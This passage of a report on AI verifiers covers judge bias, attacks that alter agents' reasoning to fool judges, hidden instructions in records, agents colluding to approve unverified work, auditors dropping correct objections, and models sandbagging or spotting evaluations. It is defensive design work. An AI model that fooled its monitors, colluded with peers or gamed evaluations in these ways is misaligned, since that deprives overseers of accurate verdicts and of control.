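| 0.16 | 2.4% | 15.1% | 94.5% | 97.6% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 92.2% | 93.6% |

At a correlation of 0.39, about 5% of the answers A and B agree on are wrong. To find these errors, a company has to check a random sample of undisputed answers.

The table is still too optimistic because it assumes that the verifier's accuracy stays at 80% in every row. Suppose that every model always gets the same 80% of questions right and has an independent 50% chance on each of the rest. Each model is then right 90% of the time, and the correlation between any two is 0.44. All the disputes fall on the hard questions, where a third model is right only half the time, so using it to settle them leaves overall accuracy at 90%. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a verifier's general accuracy is a poor guide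 to its accuracy on disputes. The hard questions may not look hard to people. In Kohli's main test, how much people disagreed about a pair explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall.

On questions like these, better evidence, such as access to the bank account, would help more than a better judge.

### When the verifier reads what other agents think

A verifier can also pick up errors from the text it reads. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues submitted on 3 December 2026. The study looked back at 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. Eight models from different families reviewed the papers, and nine AI adjudicators read those reviews and recommended whether to accept each paper. In one case, all nine backed a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the human reviews instead, most recommended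 rejection.

That case was not typical. All nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews and on 5.8% after reading human ones. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conference based its decisions on them, so an adjudicator who reads them will tend to agree with the conference whether or not it was right.

The reviews are better evidence of shared blind spots. Together, the eight models missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, and their ratings were equivalent to those of about 2.4 to 3 people. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. The Paper Reviewer project at Carnegie Mellon University also found that AI reviews overlap with one another far more than human reviews do. Between 82% and 86% of the AI reviewers' individual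 criticisms were factually correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewers and 79% for the lowest-rated.

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how a deciding agent treats the material it receives. They gave eight models three jobs and changed one feature of the material at a time.

Models playing the judge in real US Supreme Court cases read arguments in which one side misstated a fact about the case's history, such as what the lower court had decided. The record contained the correct fact, and the models repeated the false version in only 2.9% of rulings.

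Models acting as the chair who decides on a conference paper read four reviews. Three were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was specific and argued for it. The models followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of these decisions were probably the model's own view, since models that saw only the paper also sometimes disagreed with the conference. Such disagreement accounted for all of Claude Opus 5's 20%, but the reviews added 47 percentage points for GLM-5.3. Removing the numerical scores made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the opinions in the text.

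Models acting as the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote reports from witnesses' evidence. When they cited a claim to which the witness had attached two limitations, they left out both in 20% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

All three results apply to the invoice. A verifier will rarely repeat a claim that the record in front of it plainly disproves. It is more likely to give weight to three other agents that say "paid" without adding evidence. It may also omit "as of Monday" from A's report, which would make an accurate statement false.

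Instructions helped somewhat when Xie and colleagues told the chair to decide independently and to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes. The chair then followed the vague majority in 28% of cases instead of 48%, but it also followed a majority with specific, well-supported reviews less often, in 91% of cases instead of 99%. A second layer of the same model added little protection. Without those instructions, the agent that made the final decision agreed with the agent below it in 933 of 944 cases. This is another reason to have the verifier examine the evidence before it reads other agents' conclusions.

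### Self-preference and verifiers from another model family

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality deserves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could tell their own summaries from others' more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models also favoured their own summaries more. Goel and colleagues found that judges also gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

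Recognition is probably only part of the cause. A model is also likely to judge a mistake plausible if it would have made the same mistake itself.

Average accuracy can hide a verifier's bias toward an agent that runs on the same model. Suppose agent A runs on the verifier's model and agent B runs on a different one. The verifier is right in 95% of the disputes that A should win and 65% of those that B should win. If each agent should win half the disputes, the verifier is right 80% of the time overall. But A wins 65% of the disputes, and a company may conclude that B is the weaker agent and stop using it. To detect the bias, the company has to take past disputes with known answers and count the verifier's errors separately for those A should have won and those B should have won. A's high win rate alone doesn't show bias, because A may be right more often.

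A verifier from a different model family than either agent avoids favouring its own model, though it may still resemble one agent more than the other. It also shares somewhat fewer errors with the agents. In Shen and Yao's disputes, other models that solved the questions from scratch did better than new copies of the model that had given both answers. But the other models may also have been stronger, so the difference in family may not fully explain the result. Kohli's panel included models from seven families and was still worth only about two independent votes.

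A model's family is therefore a rough guide at best. Since correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 in a single panel, it makes more sense to test candidate verifiers on the company's own past disputes to see which ones fail where A and B fail. Accuracy on those disputes should count for more than how different the verifier is from A and B. A relative of A that is right 90% of the time is a better choice than an unrelated model that is right 65% of the time, provided the relative's errors don't mostly go against B.

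The choice of agents A and B matters at least as much as the choice of verifier. A verifier from a new model family can improve the verdicts in disputes, but an error by one agent will lead to a dispute only if the two agents make different mistakes and rely on different sources.

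## What protects the verifier from being misled?

A verifier that judges evidence well can still reach the wrong verdict if the evidence is misleading. The record may contain false statements, or an agent may leave out a fact that counts against it. The verifier may mistake text in the record for an instruction and obey it. An attacker may also have compromised the verifier, or the verifier may collude with one of the agents.

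*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that altering an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions or their results, raised model judges' approval rate for failed work by up to 90%. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 of 863 screened works in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and found significant weaknesses in systems that use language models as judges.

### How opposition brings out missing evidence

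A verifier can test a statement in the record, but it may not notice that something is missing. Suppose B shows the verifier Tuesday's transfer of 48,000 euros and leaves out that the bank returned the money on Wednesday. Everything B has shown is true, and a verifier that doesn't look for a returned payment will decide that the company has paid. If A gains from winning the dispute, it has a reason to point out the return.

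*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows when a decision-maker can depend on what the parties tell it. A decision-maker that knows which facts might exist and what each party wants may not need the parties to compete. Such a verifier would ask B for the full bank statement up to Wednesday night and treat a refusal as a sign that the statement would hurt B's case. For a decision-maker without this knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and suspicion if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

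Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, give a short version of the argument for a choice between two options. Both parties know the facts. They can withhold evidence or show only part of it, but they can't fake it. Applied to the invoice, it goes like this:

1. If the company has paid, the right verdict favours B, and B can prove it by showing all the facts.
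2. If the company has not paid, the right verdict favours A, and A can do the same.
3. A wrong verdict would therefore always hurt a party that could have prevented it, so that party speaks up.

The agents don't have to disagree about everything. Suppose a company must decide whether to pay a supplier early in return for a discount, and should do so if its gain is at least zero. One agent favors early payment even at a loss of up to 500 euros, and the other favors it only for a gain of at least 500. If the first agent alone reports, it may hide a loss of up to 500 euros, which the second would reveal. The second has reason to hide a gain of less than 500 euros, which the first would reveal. When both report, the company always chooses correctly.

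### When opposition fails

The argument depends on the verifier being able to check what the parties show it, the parties having conflicting interests, and the parties together holding the relevant facts. A dispute between two ordinary AI agents may not meet any of these conditions.

If checking is difficult, a second party can add distortions of its own. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) points out that a decision-maker can rely on opposed parties when they would lose too much by lying, but may get conflicting advice and choose wrongly when they would lose little. In Sanesi and Vaccari's main model, parties can lie, but they lose more by telling bigger lies. Adding an opposed party improves the decision if that party would lose enough by lying. When parties lose nothing by lying and nobody can check their statements, those statements may carry no information. Signatures and direct checks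 are therefore useful on their own and also make opposed parties more useful, because they make an agent more likely to lose something by giving a false report.

The condition about facts fails when both agents rely on the same source. If A and B both use a bank summary that leaves out returned payments, neither can reveal that a payment was returned, even if that fact would help it win.

Two agents may not have opposed interests if they share an operator. If the supplier ran both agents, neither would gain by revealing a fact that hurt the supplier. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same fact or challenge each other too little. Even agents with opposed interests may both prefer to withhold a fact. If the supplier had cancelled the invoice, "paid" and "unpaid" would both be misleading answers, and neither agent would win by mentioning the cancellation.

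Most agents have no stake in a dispute. A and B send their reports and move on to other work. To get the benefit of opposing arguments, the company has to assign each agent to defend its own report and find fault with the other's, as in a debate.

Presenting evidence also takes effort, which can keep some facts hidden even when all three conditions hold. Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, analyse two parties who want to push a decision in opposite directions. If neither reports, the decision-maker chooses a default y*. When proving the truth costs the parties c₁ and c₂, neither reports if the truth lies between

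y* − c₁ and y* + c₂

because a report would change the decision too little to be worth the effort. Suppose the dispute is about how much of the invoice the company has paid, and the verifier would assume 24,000 euros if it heard nothing. If a report costs each agent as much as it would gain by moving the verdict 2,000 euros its way, the verifier won't learn the truth when it lies between 22,000 and 26,000 euros.

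Emons and Fluet show that the decision-maker sometimes does better by hearing only one party. If only the agent that wants a high figure can report, the verifier can take its silence to mean that the company has paid little. The unreported payments are then all close to zero, which is an improvement if such payments are rare. A simpler remedy for AI agents is to make reporting easy, for instance by letting them submit a transaction number instead of a written argument.

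### Deciding from direct evidence

A verifier that opens the bank account itself depends less on what A and B choose to show. For the same reason, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* doesn't let record evidence settle a claim about the world. The main drawbacks are that checking directly takes time and requires access. The verifier also still has to give the evidence more weight than the agent's account of it. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* could see screenshots of what the agents had done, but altered reasoning still misled them.

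That study tested several protections on nine models from 2024 and 2025, using 800 recorded runs of agents that carried out tasks on websites. One was a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning. The table shows how much altered reasoning with false claims raised the share of failed runs that a judge approved:

| Judge | Increase without the warning (points) | Increase with the warning (points) |
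|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

More computation also helped. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 reduced the increase in wrong approvals by more than a third. Taking the majority of 32 GPT-4o verdicts instead of four reduced it by about a tenth.

A strong warning, or removing all of the agent's reasoning from the record, reduced the number of verdicts that altered reasoning could flip by as much as 30% to 40%, but the judges then recognised 10 to 20 percentage points fewer of the runs that had succeeded. Without the reasoning, they probably found it harder to understand why an agent had taken a particular action. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that the protections mostly made the judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from false claims.

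Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common tampering is. If one failed run in 100 contains altered reasoning, a nine-point reduction, as for GPT-4o, would prevent about one wrong approval in every 1,100 failed runs, while a ten-point loss would mean rejecting one successful run in ten. A stricter judge probably also catches more ordinary failures, so this comparison understates its benefit. When the verifier doubts both reports in a dispute, it can also limit the harm by looking for more evidence or abstaining instead of rejecting a correct report.

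### Fixing the criteria first

If the verifier decides what would count as proof before it reads either answer, a persuasive answer can't change the test. But general criteria seem to offer little protection against a judge's own preferences.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. Both ranks were for the same answer, so its quality could not explain a difference. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did, with differences ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

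The judges had five fixed criteria, including accuracy and completeness. The average difference without these criteria, on a sample of 100 questions, was 1.26 places, practically the same as with them. In *Gaming the Judge*, having the judge first list what the task required reduced the effect of altered reasoning for some models, but less consistently than the warning did.

A specific test, such as whether a transfer for the full amount left the account by Wednesday, gives the judge much less discretion than a criterion such as "accuracy". Tapwal and colleagues' locked notes, which made judges less sensitive to labels, also commit the judge to particular evidence before it chooses.

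A specific test can reject a correct answer that its author didn't foresee. For example, if a company settled an invoice by offsetting it against money the supplier owed, a search for a transfer would find nothing. The verifier should therefore be able to add a check after reading the reports, as long as it records that it did so and why.

### Hiding the agents' identities

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, measured the effect of labels separately from that of writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the sets contained none of their own writing. The models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 on four criteria. They scored a set 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labelled as their own selection than when the same set was labelled as another model's, whether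 or not the label was true. Hiding the labels removes this effect. In a separate test without labels, the models did not favour their own sets once the researchers had accounted for quality and excluded two models that gave nearly everything similar scores.

Ansari and colleagues found almost no benefit from hiding names when the judges read ordinary text. On 200 of the medical questions, models placed their own answers 1.24 places higher with names hidden and 1.15 places higher with names shown. The judges may have been responding to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning, which remain when names are hidden. They may also have had consistent views about what makes a good medical answer. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that ranked its own answer higher than the others did may sometimes have been right.

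For the invoice, a program could reduce both reports to the same few fields, such as the invoice number, date, amount and source. This would remove the names and most of the style, but also any details that don't fit the fields. Neither study tested this approach.

Hiding identities can also deprive the verifier of information it may need, such as whether an agent had access to the bank account or authority to approve a payment. Code can check those facts separately and give the verifier only the result, for example "this agent had access to the account on Wednesday".

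### Stated confidence, hidden instructions and read-only access

Three other protections make sense in principle, but Ansari and colleagues, Chae and colleagues, and *Gaming the Judge* do not measure how much these protections help or how many correct answers they would cause a verifier to reject.

The first safeguard is to ignore how confident an agent says it is, as the Conflict Resolution Tracer does. The verifier loses some information if an agent's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but a company can use past disputes to check whether it is before relying on confidence.

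The verifier should also treat everything in the record as data. If a bank reference contains an instruction, the verifier should report the instruction and not carry it out. Telling a model to do this is only a partial safeguard, since the model may not follow the rule. A stronger design has one model read the free text and fill in fixed fields, which code checks before a second model sees them. The second model never reads the original text, so it can't obey an instruction hidden there, but it may also miss a genuine note that explains an unusual payment.

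Read-only access limits the damage when the other protections fail. A misled verifier could still give the wrong verdict, but it couldn't pay an invoice, edit a ledger or delete its own logs. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, so the verifier should also be unable to send data to outsiders. Some checks have to change something, for example by running a program that writes files. The verifier can run those on a copy, but this takes time and the copy may not behave exactly like the live system.

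### Are models lenient with their relatives?

A verifier may favor an agent from its own model family even if nobody has tampered with the evidence. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models. Although no model judged its own answers, each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Accounting for answer quality, length and style hardly changed the result. Much of the preference seemed related to familiarity, because judges found text from their own family easier to predict.

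The models were old and unreliable, and 55.4% of their verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. But newer judges show a similar tendency. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. They were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, even after the analysis allowed for each judge's strictness and each model's response quality.

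Models can also treat members of their own family better when they aren't judging. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied five models in seven settings. In one, an agent could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another agent could work. Across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards agents labelled as their own family than towards others, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards its own. On average, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by at most 13 percentage points.

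Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has established a link between such consideration and collusion in current models. They mention an attack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the evaluation group METR, agents joined the attack out of "a general inclination to help their peers". It is unclear whether the agents cared about each other's welfare or saw the whole group as themselves.

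A model's stated disapproval of collusion is weak evidence that it will refuse to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two models were offered a secret advantage in a game. They called it unfair in 87.5% and 90% of their explanations, yet one model refused it and the other accepted.

### How agents learn to approve each other's work

Agents that check each other repeatedly can learn to skip the checks. *PROVE* (2026) describes an experiment by Shi and colleagues on ten models. In 93.6% of runs, pairs of agents began to approve each other's work without the required evidence.

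Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used the same set-up to find out what stops this once it has started. Each agent checks a piece of code and then approves or rejects the other agent's check. The rules allow approval only on the basis of the other's complete log, but the agents' messages are too short to hold one. They should therefore always reject. However, they earn points when a verdict matches whether the work was correct, so approval usually pays. The table shows how often both agents approved after Cahyono changed the conditions:

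| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for each unverified approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty and a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent only partly solved the problem. Without rewards, the newcomer never approved unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. With rewards, the pair usually began approving unverified work again within five rounds, even when the newcomer was a different model.

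The most effective practical remedy was to let the agents send complete logs. When Cahyono then planted faulty work, agents that had been approving without evidence accepted only 0, 0 and 2 of 45 faulty items, depending on the model. This suggests that they had learned to bypass an unworkable rule and were not trying to protect bad work. Their earlier approvals are therefore weak evidence that a verifier would knowingly cover for another agent, but good evidence that a verifier without access to the full record may learn to approve work without it.

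A company can reduce this risk by giving the verifier the complete record, starting each dispute with a fresh memory, and not rewarding it for closing cases. However, *PROVE* notes that restricting an agent's history also removes what makes it useful over long periods. The company can keep the results of past disputes in a separate database and use code to calculate each agent's track record, so the verifier doesn't have to remember its earlier dealings with A and B.

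## Who checks the verifier?

Suppose the company doubts the verdict that B is right and asks a second verifier to review it. If the second verifier agrees, both may have made the same mistake. If it disagrees, the company has a new conflict between two trusted agents and needs a third verifier. As *Grading the Graders* (2026) puts it, "every judge needs a judge". Adding layers of the same kind of model doesn't help much, because in Xie and colleagues' tests the model with the final say almost always agreed with the one below it.

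*Grading the Graders* argues that a chain of judges can end at a check a program can decide, at a definition, or at an agreed standard. In the paper's own system, the chain ends at an equation solver for mathematics and at the case data for medical questions. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system in which the chain ends with a proof. A language model translates the user's instructions into formal rules and extracts facts from the agent's work. A solver then proves whether the facts satisfy the rules, without relying on any model's judgment.

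Errors can still enter before the solver runs. *VReAct* (2026) points out that a fixed check passes any error its rule doesn't cover. If the invoice rule checks only whether 48,000 euros left the account by Wednesday, the solver will prove the invoice "paid" even if the bank returned the money an hour later. If the model misreads the reference on the transfer, the solver will reason correctly from a false fact. Someone still has to check the rules and the model's reading of the evidence.

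### Planted disputes with known answers

The company can test the verifier on made-up disputes. It might copy some old bank data, remove one transfer, and write two reports that disagree about whether the transfer took place. The company knows the right answer because it created the case, so it doesn't need another judge.

The number of cases it needs depends on the error rate it wants to rule out. A verifier with error rate p gets n independent cases right in a row with probability

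(1 − p)ⁿ

A verifier with a 2% error rate has a 4.9% chance of making no errors in 149 planted disputes. So after about 150 planted disputes without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate on such cases is below 2%. If the verifier makes one error, the company needs 236 cases to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

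A good verifier can easily fail this test, since one that is wrong 1% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting 149 cases right in a row. The test also covers only the overall error rate. To show the same for each of the four possible verdicts (A is right, B is right, neither, undecided), the company needs 149 cases of each kind, or 596 in total. It can run them all before it starts using the verifier, but should repeat them whenever the provider changes the model.

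The main weakness of testing a verifier is that the results apply only to cases like those tested. A verifier that scores perfectly on missing transfers may still fail on cancelled invoices or hidden instructions. It may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models could tell when they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations.

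*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a way to check whether an agent behaves differently when it is told it is being tested. The tester gives the agent the same task several times and changes only what the instructions say about monitoring, for example "this is production" or "you are being evaluated". If a verifier's verdicts change, its test scores are a poor guide to how it will judge real disputes.

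### Panels of auditors

Another approach is to have a panel review the verifier's work. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose a network of auditors for this kind of job, with no central authority. It checks a model's written reasoning as follows:

1. Software splits the reasoning into small pieces, from the overall goal down to single calculations, and records which pieces depend on which.
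2. It sends each piece to code, language models or human experts, depending on how difficult the piece is.
3. Each auditor has deposited money, called a stake. The system picks a panel at random, and auditors with larger stakes are more likely to be chosen.
4. Each auditor first submits a hash of its vote combined with a random number. The auditors reveal their votes only after everyone has submitted, so nobody can copy the majority.
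5. A piece passes if auditors holding about two-thirds of the panel's stake approve it. Auditors who vote with the panel earn a reward, and those who vote against it may lose part of their stake.

Human experts hear appeals, and a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite stores the verdicts. Huang and colleagues assume the following about the three kinds of auditor:

| Auditor | Share of the pieces | Error rate | Cost per check |
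|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60–70% | 0% | $0.001–0.01 |
| Language model | 25–35% | about 5% | $0.01–0.10 |
| Human expert | 5–10% | about 30% | $1–10 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the experts' high error rate to human variability and fatigue. They also allow for up to 10% of the experts being malicious.

In the paper's experiments, the system reached 72.4% accuracy, a reported 4% to 18% better than the methods it was compared with, and it held up when 20% of the network was corrupt. In studies with 30 human participants, it scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. At 72.4% accuracy, the system still gets more than a quarter of cases wrong, so this kind of audit is far from conclusive.

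The voting rule also makes it hard for sound work to pass. If 10% of experts are malicious and the rest are right 70% of the time, a randomly chosen expert votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. With five experts and equal stakes, a piece needs four votes to pass, so a sound piece would pass only 39% of the time and a faulty one 7%.

These figures assume that the auditors' errors are independent. This is doubtful for language models, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using auditors from different model families.

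The rewards also have a weakness, because they treat a vote as correct if it agrees with the panel. In the paper's example, an honest expert earns at least 3 units per piece on average, while someone who always votes against the panel can lose 4. This discourages sabotage, but it also punishes an expert who notices a mistake everyone else missed. And because each auditor sees only a few pieces, an error that spans several pieces can get through. One auditor might confirm that the ledger showed no payment, and another that "no payment" means "unpaid", without either noticing that the ledger was two days old.

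### When the losing agent can reply

In an appeal, unlike a panel's review, the losing side can point to a specific mistake. Outsiders must therefore be able to examine the verdict, which *Agent-as-a-Verifier* says should be open to being "inspected, replayed, and challenged". But the losing side can also persuade a verifier to abandon a correct verdict.

The May 2026 Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports an experiment with 150 cases. In each case, one AI agent made a decision about a purchase, an access request, or a model release, and an AI auditor checked it against a policy. The evidence always fell slightly short of what the policy required. The auditor gave a first verdict in private, the agent usually could respond, and the auditor then gave its final verdict.

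In one case, an agent proposed approving a model that had passed its overall test but did worse for small businesses. The policy allowed this only if the weakness had been disclosed or there was an approved plan to deal with it. The auditor correctly objected. The agent acknowledged the gap but argued that disclosure and later testing would address it.

In 12% of cases, the auditor withdrew a correct objection and approved the decision after the agent replied without offering new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence reduced this to 4%. In the 25 cases where the agent could not reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, the chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases would be only about 4%. The replies therefore probably caused at least some of the failures, but 25 cases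 are too few to estimate what share.

The experiment can't show whether replies do more harm than good. Approval was always the wrong answer, so no agent had the chance to correct an auditor that had wrongly objected. In a real dispute, agent A might rightly point out that the verifier had opened the wrong bank account.

The post suggests a rule that would keep this benefit. If the auditor has objected that a requirement isn't met, it may approve only if the agent supplies evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. The post also gives the main objection, that a new argument about old evidence is sometimes a good reason to change one's mind. Letting the auditor withdraw a requirement allows for that, and whoever audits the verdict can check the explanation.

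Strange Loop Canon concludes that "audit independence is not a property of the model" but of the system around it, including what the auditor sees, who can answer it, and what would justify a change of verdict. The post compares this to a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors wrote less reliable reports when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. The company that sells an AI auditor also needs the firm's next contract, even though the AI itself does not.

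### Bonds and challenge periods

Tomašev and colleagues propose using money to make people contest bad work. An agent that takes on a task must first put a stake in escrow, where neither side can touch it. The client then has a fixed period to challenge the result, and must post a bond of the same size to do so. If software can't resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the agent gets its stake back. If nobody objects in time, the work counts as successful, but an error found later still lowers the agent's reputation.

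A company could ask the provider of a verifier for such a stake. Suppose both bonds are 1,000 euros, the winner takes the loser's bond, and preparing a challenge costs 100 euros. Someone with nothing else at stake would challenge a verdict only if they had at least a 55% chance of winning. But a supplier who could recover 48,000 euros by winning would gain on average from any challenge with more than about a 2% chance of success. The bonds would have to be nearly 5,900 euros each to discourage the supplier from challenges with less than a 10% chance, and a small supplier might not be able to afford that even with a good case.

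The time limit also means that the supplier who complained after six months that the money never arrived would probably be too late to claim the bond, and a loss of reputation wouldn't get the supplier its money. The panel can also be wrong, but its decision ends the regress because both sides agreed in advance to accept it. That makes the decision an agreed standard in the sense of *Grading the Graders*.

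### Why checkers stop checking

A challenge period works only if someone looks for errors, and people have little reason to look when errors are rare. Suppose checking a verdict costs 1 euro and finding a wrong one earns 20 euros. If one verdict in 1,000 is wrong, a check earns 2 cents on average. Checking pays only if more than 5% of verdicts are wrong, so people have no financial reason to keep checking a reliable verifier and might not notice if it became unreliable.

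Truebit lets a blockchain hand over large computations to outsiders and settles disputes about them by bisection. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), Truebit forces the party doing a computation to submit a wrong answer in about one of every thousand tasks. A checker who reports the error wins a large jackpot. Nobody can predict which tasks contain planted errors, so checkers have a reason to examine them all.

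The jackpot has to be large. If a check costs 1 euro and one task in 1,000 has a planted error, the jackpot must be at least 1,000 euros for a checker to break even. The size of the jackpot also limits how difficult the tasks can be, because at the same error rate, 1,000 euros wouldn't cover checks that cost 5 euros each.

Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, object that checkers can't tell whether taking part will pay. Someone who checks 1,000 tasks at a cost of 1,000 euros has a 37% chance of meeting no planted error. The reward also shrinks exponentially as more people report the same error, which stops one person from claiming it many times under different names but makes income even less certain. The paper instead proposes picking several parties at random to do each task and splitting the fee evenly among them. Each would have to prove that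 it did the work itself rather than copying the result, and outsiders could still challenge the answer.

Planted errors are harder to use with AI verdicts than with computations, because someone has to invent wrong verdicts that look plausible. Checkers who learn to recognise the artificial ones could collect the jackpots and ignore everything else. But a company can use the idea without a blockchain or large jackpots, by mixing a few wrong verdicts into the cases its own staff review and counting how many they catch.

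### Sending cases to people

Having a human review every verdict may not improve the results. Suppose the verifier is wrong in 2% of cases, and the reviewer catches half of its errors but also overturns 1% of its correct verdicts. The reviewer removes errors in 1% of all cases and adds new ones in 0.98%, so the error rate only falls from 2% to 1.98%.

Escalating the disputes the verifier is most likely to get wrong works better. Suppose a tenth of the disputes contain three-quarters of the errors. If the same clerk reviews only those, the overall error rate falls from 2% to about 1.3%, with a tenth of the work.

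Reid and colleagues recommend letting fixed policies handle low-risk, reversible actions. They recommend human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact, or new in kind, that affect outsiders, or that come with low confidence. By these criteria, a person should review a verdict that would release 48,000 euros to a supplier, but doesn't have to review one that only adds a note to the ledger.

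The verifier shouldn't decide for itself which cases it can handle. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) took 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent and tested whether language models could tell which ones a verifier can check and which need judgement. Every model tended to overstate what could be checked, though by how much is very uncertain because only 24 of the conditions truly needed judgement. The paper concludes that organisations in regulated fields should set the verifier's limits in advance. For disputes, this could mean a written list of cases that always go to a person, such as any payment above 10,000 euros.

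People may also approve whatever they receive. Reid and colleagues describe automation bias, in which reviewers trust automated results too much and stop forming their own view. Repeated requests for approval also wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar effect, alarm fatigue, when a system asks for attention too often. Both papers draw on earlier research about people and automation, but neither gives a figure for how often reviewers catch a verifier's mistakes, so a company has to measure this itself.

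A reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show whether they read the verdicts they approve. If 2% of verdicts are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 98% of the time. Deliberately planted wrong verdicts will expose this reviewer at once. Reid and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers on old cases. People with plenty of time first establish the right answer, and the company then checks whether reviewers reach it under a normal workload.

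The same report recommends a limit on how many cases each reviewer handles. If the queue grows too long, the company should slow the agents down or add reviewers. It should also leave some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to disagree with the verifier. For the invoice, the clerk could look at the bank account and write down an answer before seeing the verdict. This takes longer, but makes it much harder for the clerk to approve the verdict without reading it.

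### Who appoints the verifier and who can overrule it?

The answer depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, and applied to a verifier, they look roughly like this:

| Setting | Who appoints the verifier | Who can overrule it | Who answers for a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | A person it has authorised | The organisation, through a named owner |
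| Several organisations share a framework | The members jointly, or the platform they use | The arbitrator named in their agreement | Whoever the agreement makes liable |
| No common authority | Each organisation for itself, unless the two sides agree on one | Each organisation, for its own decisions | Each organisation, for what it does on the strength of the verdict |

A single organisation has the most control, because it can open every log, stop any agent and reverse a verdict. But it also applies every safeguard, so a manager who wants fewer open cases could choose a lenient verifier and loosen the rules for human review. Reid and colleagues point to the ordinary business practice of separating duties, so that nobody can both start and approve an important action. Here, the finance team could run A and B while the internal auditors choose the verifier, decide when to overrule it and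 keep the planted disputes secret.

A company can also be wrong about which setting it is in. If the supplier starts using its own agent to send invoices and answer questions, the system includes an agent the company doesn't control.

When several organisations share a framework, each can claim that its own agent acted correctly. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order for 18 units of coffee with the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents have the same record, so a verifier can't settle the dispute from the logs. It needs a shared definition of the date format and the unit, which the organisations should have agreed on beforehand.

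Reid and colleagues recommend that such agreements name the arbitrators, state what counts as evidence, and set a period in which either side can cancel a large commitment. The members also need a shared log, where each member signs the record of its own agents' actions. These safeguards work "only at human speed", but the agents may complete a deal in seconds. A waiting period before a transaction becomes final gives people time to step in.

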